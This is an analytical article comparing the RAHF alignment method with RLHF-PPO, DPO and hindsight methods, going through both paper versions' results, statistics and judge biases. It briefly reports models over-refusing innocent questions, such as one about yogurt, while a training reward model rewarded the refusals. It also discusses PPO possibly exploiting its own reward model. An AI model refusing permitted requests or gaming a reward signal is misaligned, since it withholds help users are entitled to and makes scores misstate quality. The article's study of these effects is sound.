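# RAHF compared with RLHF, DPO and hindsight methods: the experimental results

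## How RAHF works and which methods it was tested against

Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF) trains a language model towards human preferences by shifting its activations. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes to the next layer, and the model's output is computed from them. Most other preference training targets the output directly, making the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

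*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAHF. The group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, posted the paper in December 2023 and revised it in July 2024. The conference version (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) appeared under the same title that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok. The revision included new experiments, so there are two sets of results for essentially one method.

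RAHF starts from preference pairs, each made up of a query, two responses and a label showing which response is preferred. The best-known way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu and colleagues describe as complex, unstable and sensitive to its settings. Simpler methods train the language model directly on the pairs, but they object that the model then also learns from noise in the data, such as wrong labels and dull or very short responses. In RLHF, a separate reward model absorbs some of this noise. RAHF is meant to keep some of that protection without a reward model. It is not obvious that it does, because its first step also trains directly on the pairs, although the final model learns from them only indirectly, through the activations of a model trained on them.

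### The three steps

RAHF begins by teaching a model the difference between preferred and dispreferred responses. Liu and colleagues think a model with no preference training needs this step because its activations will otherwise not differ much between the two. They teach the difference in two ways.

RAHF-SCIT (the letters stand for single-model contrastive instruction tuning) uses one model and two instructions. One instruction tells the model that it is "a good, respectful and honest assistant", the other that it is "a bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant" whose responses might be useless, fabricated or offensive. Preferred responses go with the good instruction and dispreferred responses with the bad one. For a response r to a query q, with p the instruction that matches it and p* the opposite instruction, training maximises

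$$\log \frac{\exp(P^+)}{\exp(P^+)+\exp(P^-)}$$

where P⁺ is the model's score for r given p and q, and P⁻ its score for r given p* and q. The December 2023 text prints these scores as plain probabilities. In the earlier loss on which SCIT draws they are log-probabilities, and the fraction then has a simple meaning: the probability of the response under the right instruction, divided by the sum of its probabilities under both. A response with probability 0.03 under the good instruction and 0.01 under the bad one gives 0.75, and training pushes that towards 1. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, keeps the model close to where it started. That matters because the activations of this model will later serve to change the original one.

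RAHF-Dual, called RAHF-DualLLMs in the 2023 version, trains two models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one on the preferred responses and the other on the dispreferred responses. This variant is easier to understand, but it requires keeping two models.

The next step extracts the difference. Take a query and a response, and run exactly the same text through the network under both conditions. In SCIT this means one model with the good instruction and then with the bad one; in Dual, the good instruction goes to the preferred model and the bad instruction to the dispreferred model. At each chosen layer l, and at each token of the response, subtract:

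$$v_l = A_l(\text{preferred}) - A_l(\text{dispreferred})$$

The result is the difference vector. Both runs have to use the same response. Otherwise, the tenth token might be a verb in one run and a comma in the other, and the subtraction would mostly record that difference. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that, for such methods in general, matched pairs isolate the target concept better than unrelated examples do.

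One could stop here and simply add the vector to the activations whenever the model answers a query. But the vector depends on the text, so each answer would need extra runs through the network to compute it. RAHF instead trains the change into the model, with a procedure that comes almost unchanged from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. It attaches a LoRA adapter (low-rank adaptation: small added matrices, with the model's own weights left fixed) and trains the adapter until the activations match a shifted target:

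$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| A_{\text{LoRA}} - (A_{\text{base}} + \alpha v_l) \right\|^2$$

Here A_base is the activation without the adapter, A_LoRA is the activation with it, and alpha sets the strength of the shift. Liu and colleagues call this a mean squared error, although their printed formula leaves out the square, which doesn't change the target. After training, the adapter can be merged into the weights, so the model takes no more compute to run than before.

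Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. For some token the preferred condition gives (0.9, 0.4) and the dispreferred condition gives (0.7, 0.5), so the difference v is (0.2, −0.1). With alpha = 5 the shift is (1.0, −0.5). If the base model's activation is (0.6, 0.3), the target is (1.6, −0.2). An adapter that produces (1.2, 0.0) misses by (−0.4, 0.2), which gives a squared error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and the next training step adjusts the adapter to reduce this error. The target lies well outside the range of either condition because RAHF shifts the base activation by five times the difference from "bad assistant" to "good assistant".

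The paper gives the layers as (10, 20, 2), for start, stop and step. If this works like Python's range function, which leaves out the stop value, the layers are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B, the Meta model used in the main experiments. Liu and colleagues argue that early layers have not yet captured the whole text and that the top layers are too specific to the task. They took these layers and the alpha of 5 from Zou and colleagues, who had used the same settings to make a chat model of the same size more truthful. Liu and colleagues later tested other values of both in ablations.

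In the 2024 version, Dual trains the adapter only on the first 64 tokens of each response, because the instruction's influence fades as the response goes on and including later tokens made performance worse.

### The competitors

Preferred-SFT, the simplest baseline, is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. It discards the dispreferred responses, so the model has no way of learning what to avoid. This fine-tuning is also half of RAHF-Dual's first step, and in the 2024 version, RAHF-Dual's preferred model uses the same training settings. The gap between Preferred-SFT and RAHF-Dual is therefore a fairly direct measure of the combined value of the dispreferred model and the activation steps.

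RLHF-PPO is the standard pipeline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay it out in three phases. First comes supervised fine-tuning. Then a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, learns to score preferred responses above dispreferred ones. With y_w the preferred and y_l the dispreferred response to a query x, its loss is

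$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the last phase the language model writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model to raise the score. A KL penalty limits how far the model may move from its starting point, since the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it has seen. PPO also needs a value function, a further network that estimates the reward to come. RAHF shares the preference pairs with this pipeline and little else.

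Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model by algebra. The objective of RLHF, reward minus KL penalty, has a known best solution, and one can turn that solution around to express the reward in terms of the language model itself. A term that is expensive to compute appears on the way, but it is the same for both responses to a query and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What Rafailov and colleagues end up with is a loss on the pairs alone:

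$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over the data. Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref a frozen reference model, and β the strength of the KL limit. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, then with β = 0.1, the value in the RAHF experiments, the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the procedure to supervised learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint has not gone away, because the reference model carries it.

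In the RAHF paper, DPO's reference model is the preferred model from RAHF-Dual, so both methods use this model. The choice is reasonable, since Rafailov and colleagues themselves recommend a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses when the one that generated the data is not available. In these experiments, DPO also trained through a LoRA adapter, whereas RLHF-PPO and HIR updated all the weights.

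*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), which turns a model's failures into training examples by changing the instruction to fit the answer. For example, if a model gives a wrong answer to the instruction "give a correct answer", HIR changes the instruction to "give a wrong answer". The original algorithm alternates between sampling new answers from the model and relabelling them. Its loss is the sum of a supervised loss, a contrastive loss that raises the probability of an answer under its own instruction relative to other instructions, and an entropy term that keeps the answers varied.

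SCIT's first step is a form of HIR training. Liu and colleagues say they used the same settings and dropped the supervised loss, so comparing HIR with RAHF-SCIT comes close to testing what the activation steps add. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the paper. However, their HIR differs slightly from the original. Its listed settings have two passes over the data, no sampling rounds and a KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues say they also added to SCIT "following HIR". Zhang and colleagues had listed not needing a KL penalty as one of HIR's advantages. They had also developed HIR on reasoning puzzles, where a script can check the answer, rather than on human preferences.

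RAHF takes its last step from LORRA (low-rank representation adaptation), a method by Zou and colleagues. LORRA computes a difference vector from two contrasting instructions, then trains an adapter to move the model's activations towards their base values plus a multiple of that vector. It uses no preference data. Wehner and colleagues describe a version with one fixed direction for all inputs, but Zou and colleagues' published algorithm can compute a new vector for each text, and RAHF resembles this version. Liu and colleagues include LORRA in their comparison because it is in effect RAHF without the first step. LORRA relies on the model already having a usable internal distinction between good and bad behaviour. Zou and colleagues worked mostly with chat models that had been through preference training, whereas in the RAHF comparison LORRA has to start from a model that has had only supervised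 fine-tuning.

The RAHF experiments leave out one hindsight method, Chain of Hindsight. Liu and colleagues cite *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023; a different Liu) under its earlier title, *Languages are Rewards*, as related work next to HIR, but they did not test the method. Chain of Hindsight puts several answers into one training sequence, for example a query, then "Bad:" with a poor answer, then "Good:" with a better one, so the model has the poor answer in its context while it learns to write the better one. HIR shows the model one answer at a time. "Hindsight" in the RAHF results therefore means HIR alone. Chain of Hindsight would have been a more natural comparison, because it was built for human preference data and tested on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the same data as in RAHF's first experiments.

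### The automatic judges

Human volunteers compared some of the responses, but most of the scores come from two kinds of automatic judge.

One judge is a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. It assigns a number to each response given its query, and a method's score is the average over the test queries. Rafailov and colleagues prove that preferences stay the same if the numbers for a query all shift by the same amount, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same reward model on the same queries. This judge also favours RLHF-PPO, which trains specifically to raise a reward model's output. If the two reward models learned from the same data, they may well share errors, which PPO tends to exploit.

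The other judge is GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. It reads a query with two responses and picks the better one based on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A method's win rate is the share of queries on which GPT-4 picks its response over a reference response. GPT-4's choice can depend on which response comes first, so for direct comparisons between methods, Liu and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The 2024 experiments use two public benchmarks that also rely on GPT-4. AlpacaEval reports a win rate against fixed reference responses, while in MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers in two-turn conversations across eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding.

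Liu and colleagues trust GPT-4 more than the reward models as a judge, partly because it explains its verdicts. Those explanations are weak evidence, since a model can write a plausible justification for a bad choice. A better reason to trust GPT-4 in the first experiments is that people labelled the preference pairs, so none of the methods was trained on GPT-4's preferences. This reason doesn't apply to the 2024 experiments, which used training data from UltraFeedback, a collection whose preference ratings came from GPT-4.

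## December 2023: the first experiments, in which RLHF stayed ahead

Liu and colleagues first tested RAHF on single-turn dialogue, in which the model answers a single query. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions with three passes over Alpaca, a Stanford collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca has no preference pairs, so they took those from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which Rafailov and colleagues had used for DPO. That dataset has about 170,000 dialogues. An unidentified language model wrote the responses, and people labeled them by preference. Liu and colleagues applied every method to the same Alpaca-tuned model and compared the results on 200 test prompts.

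### Two reward models

For the reward-model scores, every model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The table gives the average scores and the GPT-4 win rates discussed below.

| Method | Reward model trained for the experiments | Third-party reward model | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-PPO | 1.989 | 1.112 | 0.879 |
| RAHF-Dual | 1.677 | 0.909 | 0.869 |
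| LORRA | 1.460 | 0.566 | 0.830 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 1.102 | 0.416 | 0.827 |
| DPO | 0.942 | 0.551 | 0.653 |
| HIR | 0.684 | −0.144 | 0.592 |

PPO's first place in the first column is weak evidence of its quality, because PPO trained against the same reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how too much optimisation against a learned reward model eventually worsens performance on the true objective. The KL penalty barely constrained PPO in this run. Its coefficient was 0.01, so a model that drifted by 10 units of KL divergence lost only 0.1 in reward, while the methods in the table differ by as much as 1.3.

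For example, a more recent experiment on the same Anthropic data, in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), found that models trained to put a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals a good score, but a second reward model, not used in training, penalised them.

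The second column therefore matters more. It comes from a reward model by OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Liu and colleagues say this model was trained on the same dataset, which is only partly right. The model card for OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists a tenth of the Anthropic data and five other datasets. The different training data makes the model more useful as a second check, because it is less likely to share the first model's errors.

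PPO still comes first, although its lead over RAHF-Dual shrinks from 0.312 to 0.203. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, measures over-optimisation by the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a held-out one's. The two reward models here use different scales, so a single method's gap is hard to interpret, but the gaps can be compared across methods. From the first column to the second, PPO's score falls by 0.877 and that of LORRA, which was trained without a reward model, falls by 0.894. If PPO had gained its lead mostly by exploiting quirks of its own reward model, its score should have fallen by noticeably more than LORRA's. PPO's lead therefore looks real, at least as reward models measure it.

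The second column is less kind to RAHF-SCIT, which drops behind DPO. Only RAHF-Dual beats DPO clearly on both reward models.

Greedy decoding is probably not the main reason for DPO's weak scores here, though it might have put DPO at a disadvantage. It is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0, with no randomness in the choice of each token. Rafailov and colleagues compared methods on dialogue at each method's best temperature. Their summarisation results suggest that low temperatures suit DPO, though dialogue could be different. On Reddit posts, DPO's win rate was about 61% at temperature 0, against 57% for PPO at its best temperature. On news articles, DPO's win rate fell from 36% to 31% when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.25. High temperatures also hurt DPO less than PPO.

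### GPT-4's verdicts and the weak reference

To measure win rates, GPT-4 compared each method's response with the dataset's preferred response. PPO won 87.9% of the time and RAHF-Dual 86.9%, a difference of about two prompts in 200. With so few prompts, a win rate near 87% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so these results don't establish which of the two is better. RAHF-Dual's lead of more than 20 points over DPO is far too large to be sampling noise.

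Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers shown to GPT-4. Later work supports this precaution. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, the judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. But swapping doesn't correct a preference for longer answers. The same judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%. Rafailov and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4 favored long and repetitive summaries more than people did when given a simple prompt. Some of the differences between methods could therefore come from how much each model writes.

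The high win rates are not very impressive. Even HIR, in last place, beat the human-preferred responses 59% of the time, and Preferred-SFT, which only imitates such responses, managed 63.8%. "Preferred" in this dataset means better than one other response, which may have been poor. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports removing 54 training pairs with an empty response from the Anthropic data, along with 548 with two identical responses, 634 toxic ones and 2,368 so vague that even people would struggle to choose. These are only about 5% of the pairs, so they explain little of the high win rates. The more ordinary problem is that many preferred responses are mediocre.

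*RRHF* (2023), which introduced a method of training on ranked responses, reports reward-model scores that illustrate this. The dataset's good responses averaged −1.24 and the bad ones −1.48. An Alpaca model without any preference training scored −1.18, slightly better than the good responses. After further fine-tuning on the good responses, it scored −1.46, almost as low as the bad ones. A model can therefore beat these reference responses without having learned anything about human preferences, and imitating them can make it worse. The Alpaca model was built on the original LLaMA, but the same is probably true of models built on Llama-2.

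The comparison has no row for the untrained Alpaca model, so readers cannot tell how much of RAHF-Dual's 86.9% comes from RAHF and how much Llama-2 and Alpaca would have achieved by themselves.

The RRHF figures also partly explain DPO's poor results. PPO scored −1.03 when it started from plain Alpaca and −1.25 when it started from the version fine-tuned on good responses. In the RAHF experiments, DPO had to stay near a reference model trained to imitate those responses, whereas PPO started from plain Alpaca. RAHF-Dual used that reference model only for its difference vector. If the dataset's responses are bad to imitate, this indirect use is an advantage of RAHF, but the advantage would be smaller on data with better responses.

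### The method that learned no preferences

Without the preference training that Liu and colleagues thought necessary, LORRA had a win rate of 83.0%, against 82.7% for RAHF-SCIT, and it scored higher than RAHF-SCIT on both reward models. Liu and colleagues nevertheless claim that both RAHF variants beat every method except PPO, which can be true only if LORRA is not counted as a competitor.

This is a serious problem for SCIT because it shares its last step with LORRA, so the preference data appear to have added nothing, or even to have done some harm. RAHF-Dual does better than LORRA on all three measures, which is some evidence that its first step is useful. But their win rates differ by only 3.9 points, or about eight prompts in 200. RAHF-Dual beats DPO by 21.6 points, and LORRA beats it by 17.7 without using any preference pairs.

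One plausible reason is that the instructions already describe much of what the judge wants. The good instruction calls for responses that are helpful, truthful and harmless, among other things, and those are GPT-4's three criteria. Amplifying the effect of such an instruction should raise the win rate whether or not the model has learned from human choices. (The 2024 experiments included LORRA again, with a much worse result for it.)

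### What the volunteers preferred

Six volunteers compared RAHF's responses with those of PPO, DPO and HIR, choosing a winner or declaring a tie. HIR trailed DPO and both RAHF variants on every automatic measure, so the comparisons with PPO and DPO are more informative.

The percentages look close for PPO and lopsided for DPO, but with only 200 prompts, chance could affect the results. A sign test can measure how much. Liguori and Moreira (2018), in *Operating with Data*, explain the test with a painkiller example in which 30 patients improve, 15 get worse and 5 notice no change. The test drops the 5 and treats the other 45 as coin tosses. If the drug did nothing, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction, would be 0.0357. That is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the difference is statistically significant.

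Take RAHF-SCIT against PPO. SCIT won 29.5% of the comparisons, tied 31% and lost 39.5%, which on 200 prompts makes 59 wins, 62 ties and 79 losses. Dropping the ties leaves 138 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, SCIT would win 69 of these on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{138}}{2} \approx 5.9$$

SCIT's 59 wins are 10 below the average, or 1.7 standard deviations. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, so PPO's advantage could be luck. The same calculation for the other pairings gives:

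| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins to losses | Probability of such a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-Dual against PPO | 32% | 32.5% | 35.5% | 64 to 71 | 0.61 |
| RAHF-SCIT against PPO | 29.5% | 31% | 39.5% | 59 to 79 | 0.11 |
| RAHF-Dual against DPO | 50% | 31.5% | 18.5% | 100 to 37 | below 0.000001 |
| RAHF-SCIT against DPO | 51% | 25% | 24% | 102 to 48 | below 0.0001 |

RAHF's two wins over DPO are very unlikely to be due to chance, but its two losses to PPO could be. PPO could still be clearly better than RAHF. RAHF-Dual won 47% of its 135 decided comparisons with PPO, but its true win rate could easily lie anywhere from 39%, which would put PPO clearly ahead, to 56%.

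The volunteers also seem to have judged each comparison only once. Each of them rated 200 dialogues, which makes 1,200 judgements, exactly enough for six pairings (two RAHF variants against three competitors) on 200 prompts. With one judgement per comparison, agreement between the volunteers can't be measured. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, two people who compared the same DPO and PPO summaries agreed only 65% of the time. Such disagreement pulls results towards an even split, so the real gap between PPO and RAHF may be somewhat larger than the one in the table.

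### Uneven settings

All these comparisons also depend on whether the methods were tested under the same conditions, and the repetition penalty raises a doubt about that. Models that decode greedily tend to get stuck in loops, so *CTRL* (2019) introduced a penalty that lowers the score of every token the model has already produced. At 1.2, the value it recommends for greedy decoding, a used token's score drops from 6 to 5, which makes the token about 2.7 times less probable relative to unused tokens. Liu and colleagues report this penalty of 1.2 only for RAHF. If the other methods ran without it, some of their responses may have been repetitive for reasons unrelated to training. The omission may only be a gap in the reporting, since the 2024 text states the same penalty for all methods. In either case, it could not explain why PPO won.

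DPO's learning rate may also have been too low. Its adapter trained at 0.00002, while the adapter in RAHF's last step trained at 0.0003, fifteen times as high. The two methods minimise different losses, so the right rates need not be equal. But DPO finished only 1.5 points above Preferred-SFT in GPT-4's win rates, about three prompts in 200, as one would expect if DPO training had barely changed the model. On the same dataset, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred responses. A better-tuned DPO run might have narrowed RAHF's large lead.

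PPO is at least as sensitive. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on the Anthropic data and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it outperformed a base model. Liu and colleagues ran PPO with Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat software, adapted the settings, and got the best model in their comparison. Because these results differ, neither supports a broad conclusion about RLHF, especially since PPO falls far behind RAHF in the 2024 experiments.

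In December 2023, Liu and colleagues claimed only that RAHF was "comparable to RLHF". That is a fair description of RAHF-Dual, since PPO was ahead on every measure but clearly so only on the reward models. It is generous to RAHF-SCIT, because LORRA did as well without any preference data.

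## 2024: new data, and RAHF ahead of every baseline

For the July 2024 revision, Liu and colleagues changed both datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which had supplied the preference pairs in 2023, and took the new pairs from UltraFeedback. They also replaced the reward-model scores, on which PPO had led most clearly, with public benchmarks. They had called RAHF comparable to RLHF in December 2023, but wrote in the revised introduction that it outperformed RLHF.

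Liu and colleagues split the UltraFeedback training pairs into two parts, and DPO, HIR and Preferred-SFT trained on only one of them. PPO needs both parts, one for the reward model and one for reinforcement learning. RAHF also used both, so it trained on text that DPO did not. (In 2023 every method except PPO had trained on the whole set.) This advantage is probably smaller than the split suggests, because RAHF's last step uses only queries and responses, without the preference labels. For RAHF-Dual this step ran for 2,500 batches of eight, or 20,000 examples. Still, the extra text could account for part of a lead of three or four points.

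### The benchmarks

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, most of them simple. It shows GPT-4 each answer and its reference in random order. The *AlpacaEval* documentation (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. The high win rates in the RAHF paper are consistent with the original version, whose reference answers come from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

MT-Bench has 80 questions with one follow-up each, and GPT-4 grades the 160 answers on a ten-point scale.

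The Open LLM Leaderboard combines six tests with fixed correct answers:

- ARC: school science questions
- HellaSwag: choosing the most plausible continuation of a text
- MMLU: exam questions from many subjects
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite popular misconceptions
- Winogrande: working out what a pronoun refers to
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems

These tests mainly check whether preference training has damaged a model's knowledge or reasoning. No judge scores the answers, so a model can't gain points by writing in a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

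### How large the leads over DPO are

The table also includes ToxiGen, a test of whether a model can recognise harmful sentences.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench, both turns | ToxiGen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 5.506 | 67.45 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 5.736 | 50.85 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 5.678 | 59.26 |
| Preferred-SFT | 73.48 | 4.772 | 49.89 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 4.541 | 43.09 |
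| RLHF-PPO | 44.69 | 4.784 | 48.62 |

On AlpacaEval, SCIT beats DPO by 3.8 points, about 30 of the 805 instructions, and Dual beats it by 3.3. With this many instructions, a win rate near 87% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and DPO's has one of about 1.3. If these errors are independent, the difference between two methods has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{1.2^2+1.3^2}\approx 1.8$$

SCIT's lead is then a little over two standard errors, which chance would produce about 3% of the time, and Dual's is a little under two, which chance would produce about 6% of the time. A test that compared the methods instruction by instruction could probably detect smaller differences. But this calculation accounts only for the choice of instructions, and retraining a method with a different random seed could also change its score. SCIT's lead over DPO is probably real, and Dual's may be too.

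The win rates are less impressive than they look. The documentation lists ChatGPT at 86.1% and Claude at 88.4%, which would place SCIT, a model with 7 billion parameters, between them. But the documentation warns that the instructions may make the gap between open models and the best closed ones look smaller than it is.

MT-Bench shows no real difference between RAHF and DPO. RAHF-Dual leads DPO by 0.058, a total of about nine points over 160 graded answers, and RAHF-SCIT trails DPO by 0.172. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested how well benchmarks separate 20 leading models in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. On MT-Bench, only 22.6% of model pairs had scores whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

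On the Open LLM Leaderboard, SCIT averages 57.27, Dual 56.58, DPO 56.50 and the base model 54.94. Dual's lead over DPO is negligible, and SCIT's lead of 0.77 is suggestive at best, because several of the tests have only about a thousand questions. Most of the gain over the base model comes from TruthfulQA, which is unsurprising for a method that amplifies an instruction to be truthful, so the higher average is not much evidence of broader improvement.

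The human judgements favour RAHF more clearly. Against DPO, SCIT won 41% of its comparisons, tied 38% and lost 21%, while Dual won 35%, tied 43% and lost 22%. If the volunteers judged 200 prompts, as in 2023, both leads are statistically significant under a sign test (p < 0.001 for SCIT and about 0.02 for Dual). If they judged 100, only SCIT's lead is significant (p is about 0.02 for SCIT and 0.11 for Dual). The volunteers also preferred both variants to PPO and HIR.

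ToxiGen separates the methods most sharply, but not always in RAHF's favour. The accuracies correspond to 634 correct out of 940 sentences for SCIT, 557 for DPO and 478 for Dual. SCIT's lead over DPO and DPO's lead over Dual are each more than three standard errors. Random guessing would get about 470 right, so Dual, Preferred-SFT and PPO show almost no ability on this test. A model can recognise a hateful sentence and still write one, so Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that RAHF does not harm safety and that SCIT improves it.

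The paper also contains some errors. Liu and colleagues claim that RAHF scores best in six of the eight MT-Bench categories, but in their first-turn table it leads in only four: roleplay, reasoning, mathematics and humanities. It also leads in four when both turns are averaged. They claim a lead in science and technology, but DPO scores best there. The table gives Preferred-SFT a first-turn average of 6.013, which would put it ahead of SCIT, but its eight category scores average 5.156. (The average over both turns is correct.) On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the printed averages for PPO and HIR also do not match the scores in their rows, which average about 56.14 and 55.49. These errors do not change which method comes first overall.

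### Why PPO fell from first to last

PPO had the highest GPT-4 win rate in December 2023. In 2024 it came last on AlpacaEval, 39 points behind DPO and 29 behind Preferred-SFT. The revised paper still states that methods without a reward model lag behind reinforcement learning and refers readers to the experiments for evidence, but the new experiments contradict this claim.

PPO's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard is 1.2 points above the base model's and only 0.4 below DPO's. On MT-Bench, PPO is level with Preferred-SFT and ahead of HIR. Its score collapses only on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares its answers directly with reference answers. The base model has no AlpacaEval score, so PPO may still have improved on it there. A win rate of 44.69% is also not unusual for PPO. The AlpacaEval documentation lists an earlier PPO model, trained on human preferences, at 41.2%.

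The starting points probably explain much of the gap, although this is an inference. DPO started from Preferred-SFT, which already had a win rate of 73.48%, and added about 10 points. PPO started from the model fine-tuned on Helpful and Harmless data, whose responses are poor examples to imitate. In 2023, DPO had to stay near a model trained on those responses, and it also did badly.

If RAHF also started from the Helpful and Harmless model, as its formula suggests, a poor starting point cannot fully explain why PPO did worse than RAHF. But RAHF's training targets come from models trained on UltraFeedback responses, while PPO learns only from responses it generates. If PPO's starting model rarely writes full, detailed answers, the reward model has few to reward.

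The KL penalty may have made this worse. Liu and colleagues raised its coefficient twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 on three tasks, one of which used the Anthropic data, and the best PPO run on each task used 0.05 or 0.1. They suggest that a strong KL penalty, combined with other limits on how fast the model changes, can restrict it too much. But their models had only 2 billion parameters, and the right coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards, so their results don't prove that 0.2 was too high for the RLHF baseline.

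Other comparisons of PPO and DPO disagree on which is better. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), an early argument for PPO, gives an example with three possible responses. The preference data rank the first above the second and do not include the third. DPO can minimise its loss while giving the third response a probability of 90%, because the loss depends only on the two responses in the pair. PPO can't do this if the reference model gives the third response zero probability, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

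*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 1.2% in general domains and 2.5% in mathematics, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. After more than 3,500 training runs, Spangher and colleagues placed DPO in the top group, but not PPO. Their DPO collected new preferences during training, unlike the version in the RAHF experiments. A 39-point gap between DPO and PPO seems to result more from the starting models and settings than from the algorithms.

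### GPT-4's preference for long answers

Length is another possible reason for PPO's low win rate. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, GPT-4 picks the longer answer 68% of the time when the lengths differ noticeably, and people do so 64% of the time. In the newer version of the benchmark, one model's win rate rose from 50% to 64% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when it asked for brevity.

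The judge does not reward length alone, however. In LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to be detailed raised its win rate from 23.2% to 29.9% and its average answer length from 328 to 421 tokens. Telling it to be chatty also lengthened its answers, to 361 tokens, but barely changed its win rate. Detailed answers may be more helpful, which would justify some of the judge's preference for them.

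Sample answers in Liu and colleagues' paper show how this could hurt PPO. Asked for an executive summary of a website called Lottadigital, PPO wrote one short paragraph about a marketing agency, while DPO and both RAHF variants wrote several sections about a lottery business. Liu and colleagues praise the RAHF answers as more comprehensive and insightful, but the models probably invented the details. DPO and Dual even gave the company different awards. Liu and colleagues also call RAHF's tables of the planets accurate, although Dual gives Mercury a mass of about 302.6 million kilograms, roughly a quadrillion times too little. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, automatic judges favor style over factual accuracy.

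A few samples can't establish that PPO's answers were shorter on average. Liu and colleagues report only uncorrected win rates, although length-controlled win rates had been available since April 2024. These use a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. Length is unlikely to explain all of PPO's 39-point deficit to DPO, but it could easily explain RAHF's lead of three or four points over DPO. The human comparisons don't rule this out, since people also tend to prefer longer answers.

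UltraFeedback may also have helped some methods more than others. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* cautions that GPT-4 may favour models fine-tuned on its own outputs. Training on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback could have a similar effect, because it could teach models the preferences of the judge that later compares them. All the methods learned from these ratings in some form, but PPO may have picked up the least of these preferences because it was kept close to a model trained on other data.

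### What stayed the same, and the order of SCIT and Dual

The comparison with HIR changed least between the two sets of experiments. SCIT beat HIR by 25.6 points on AlpacaEval, close to its lead in GPT-4's win rates in December 2023, even though the base model, preference data and reference answers had all changed.

The comparison between SCIT and HIR also still comes nearest to isolating the effect of the activation steps. The 2024 loss for SCIT restores the supervised term that the 2023 version left out, so SCIT's first step is now even closer to HIR. The remaining differences are mainly the activation steps and the second part of the data. The extra data probably can't explain a 25-point gap by itself.

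However, HIR was a weak competitor. Preferred-SFT beat it in both years, so also learning from the dispreferred responses seems to have made HIR worse. The activation steps can evidently turn a poor first stage into a good model, but it is less clear that RAHF would beat a well-tuned hindsight method. Dual's 13.5-point lead over Preferred-SFT on AlpacaEval is useful evidence because Preferred-SFT is a stronger baseline. But Dual also had the additional data, so this comparison is also confounded.

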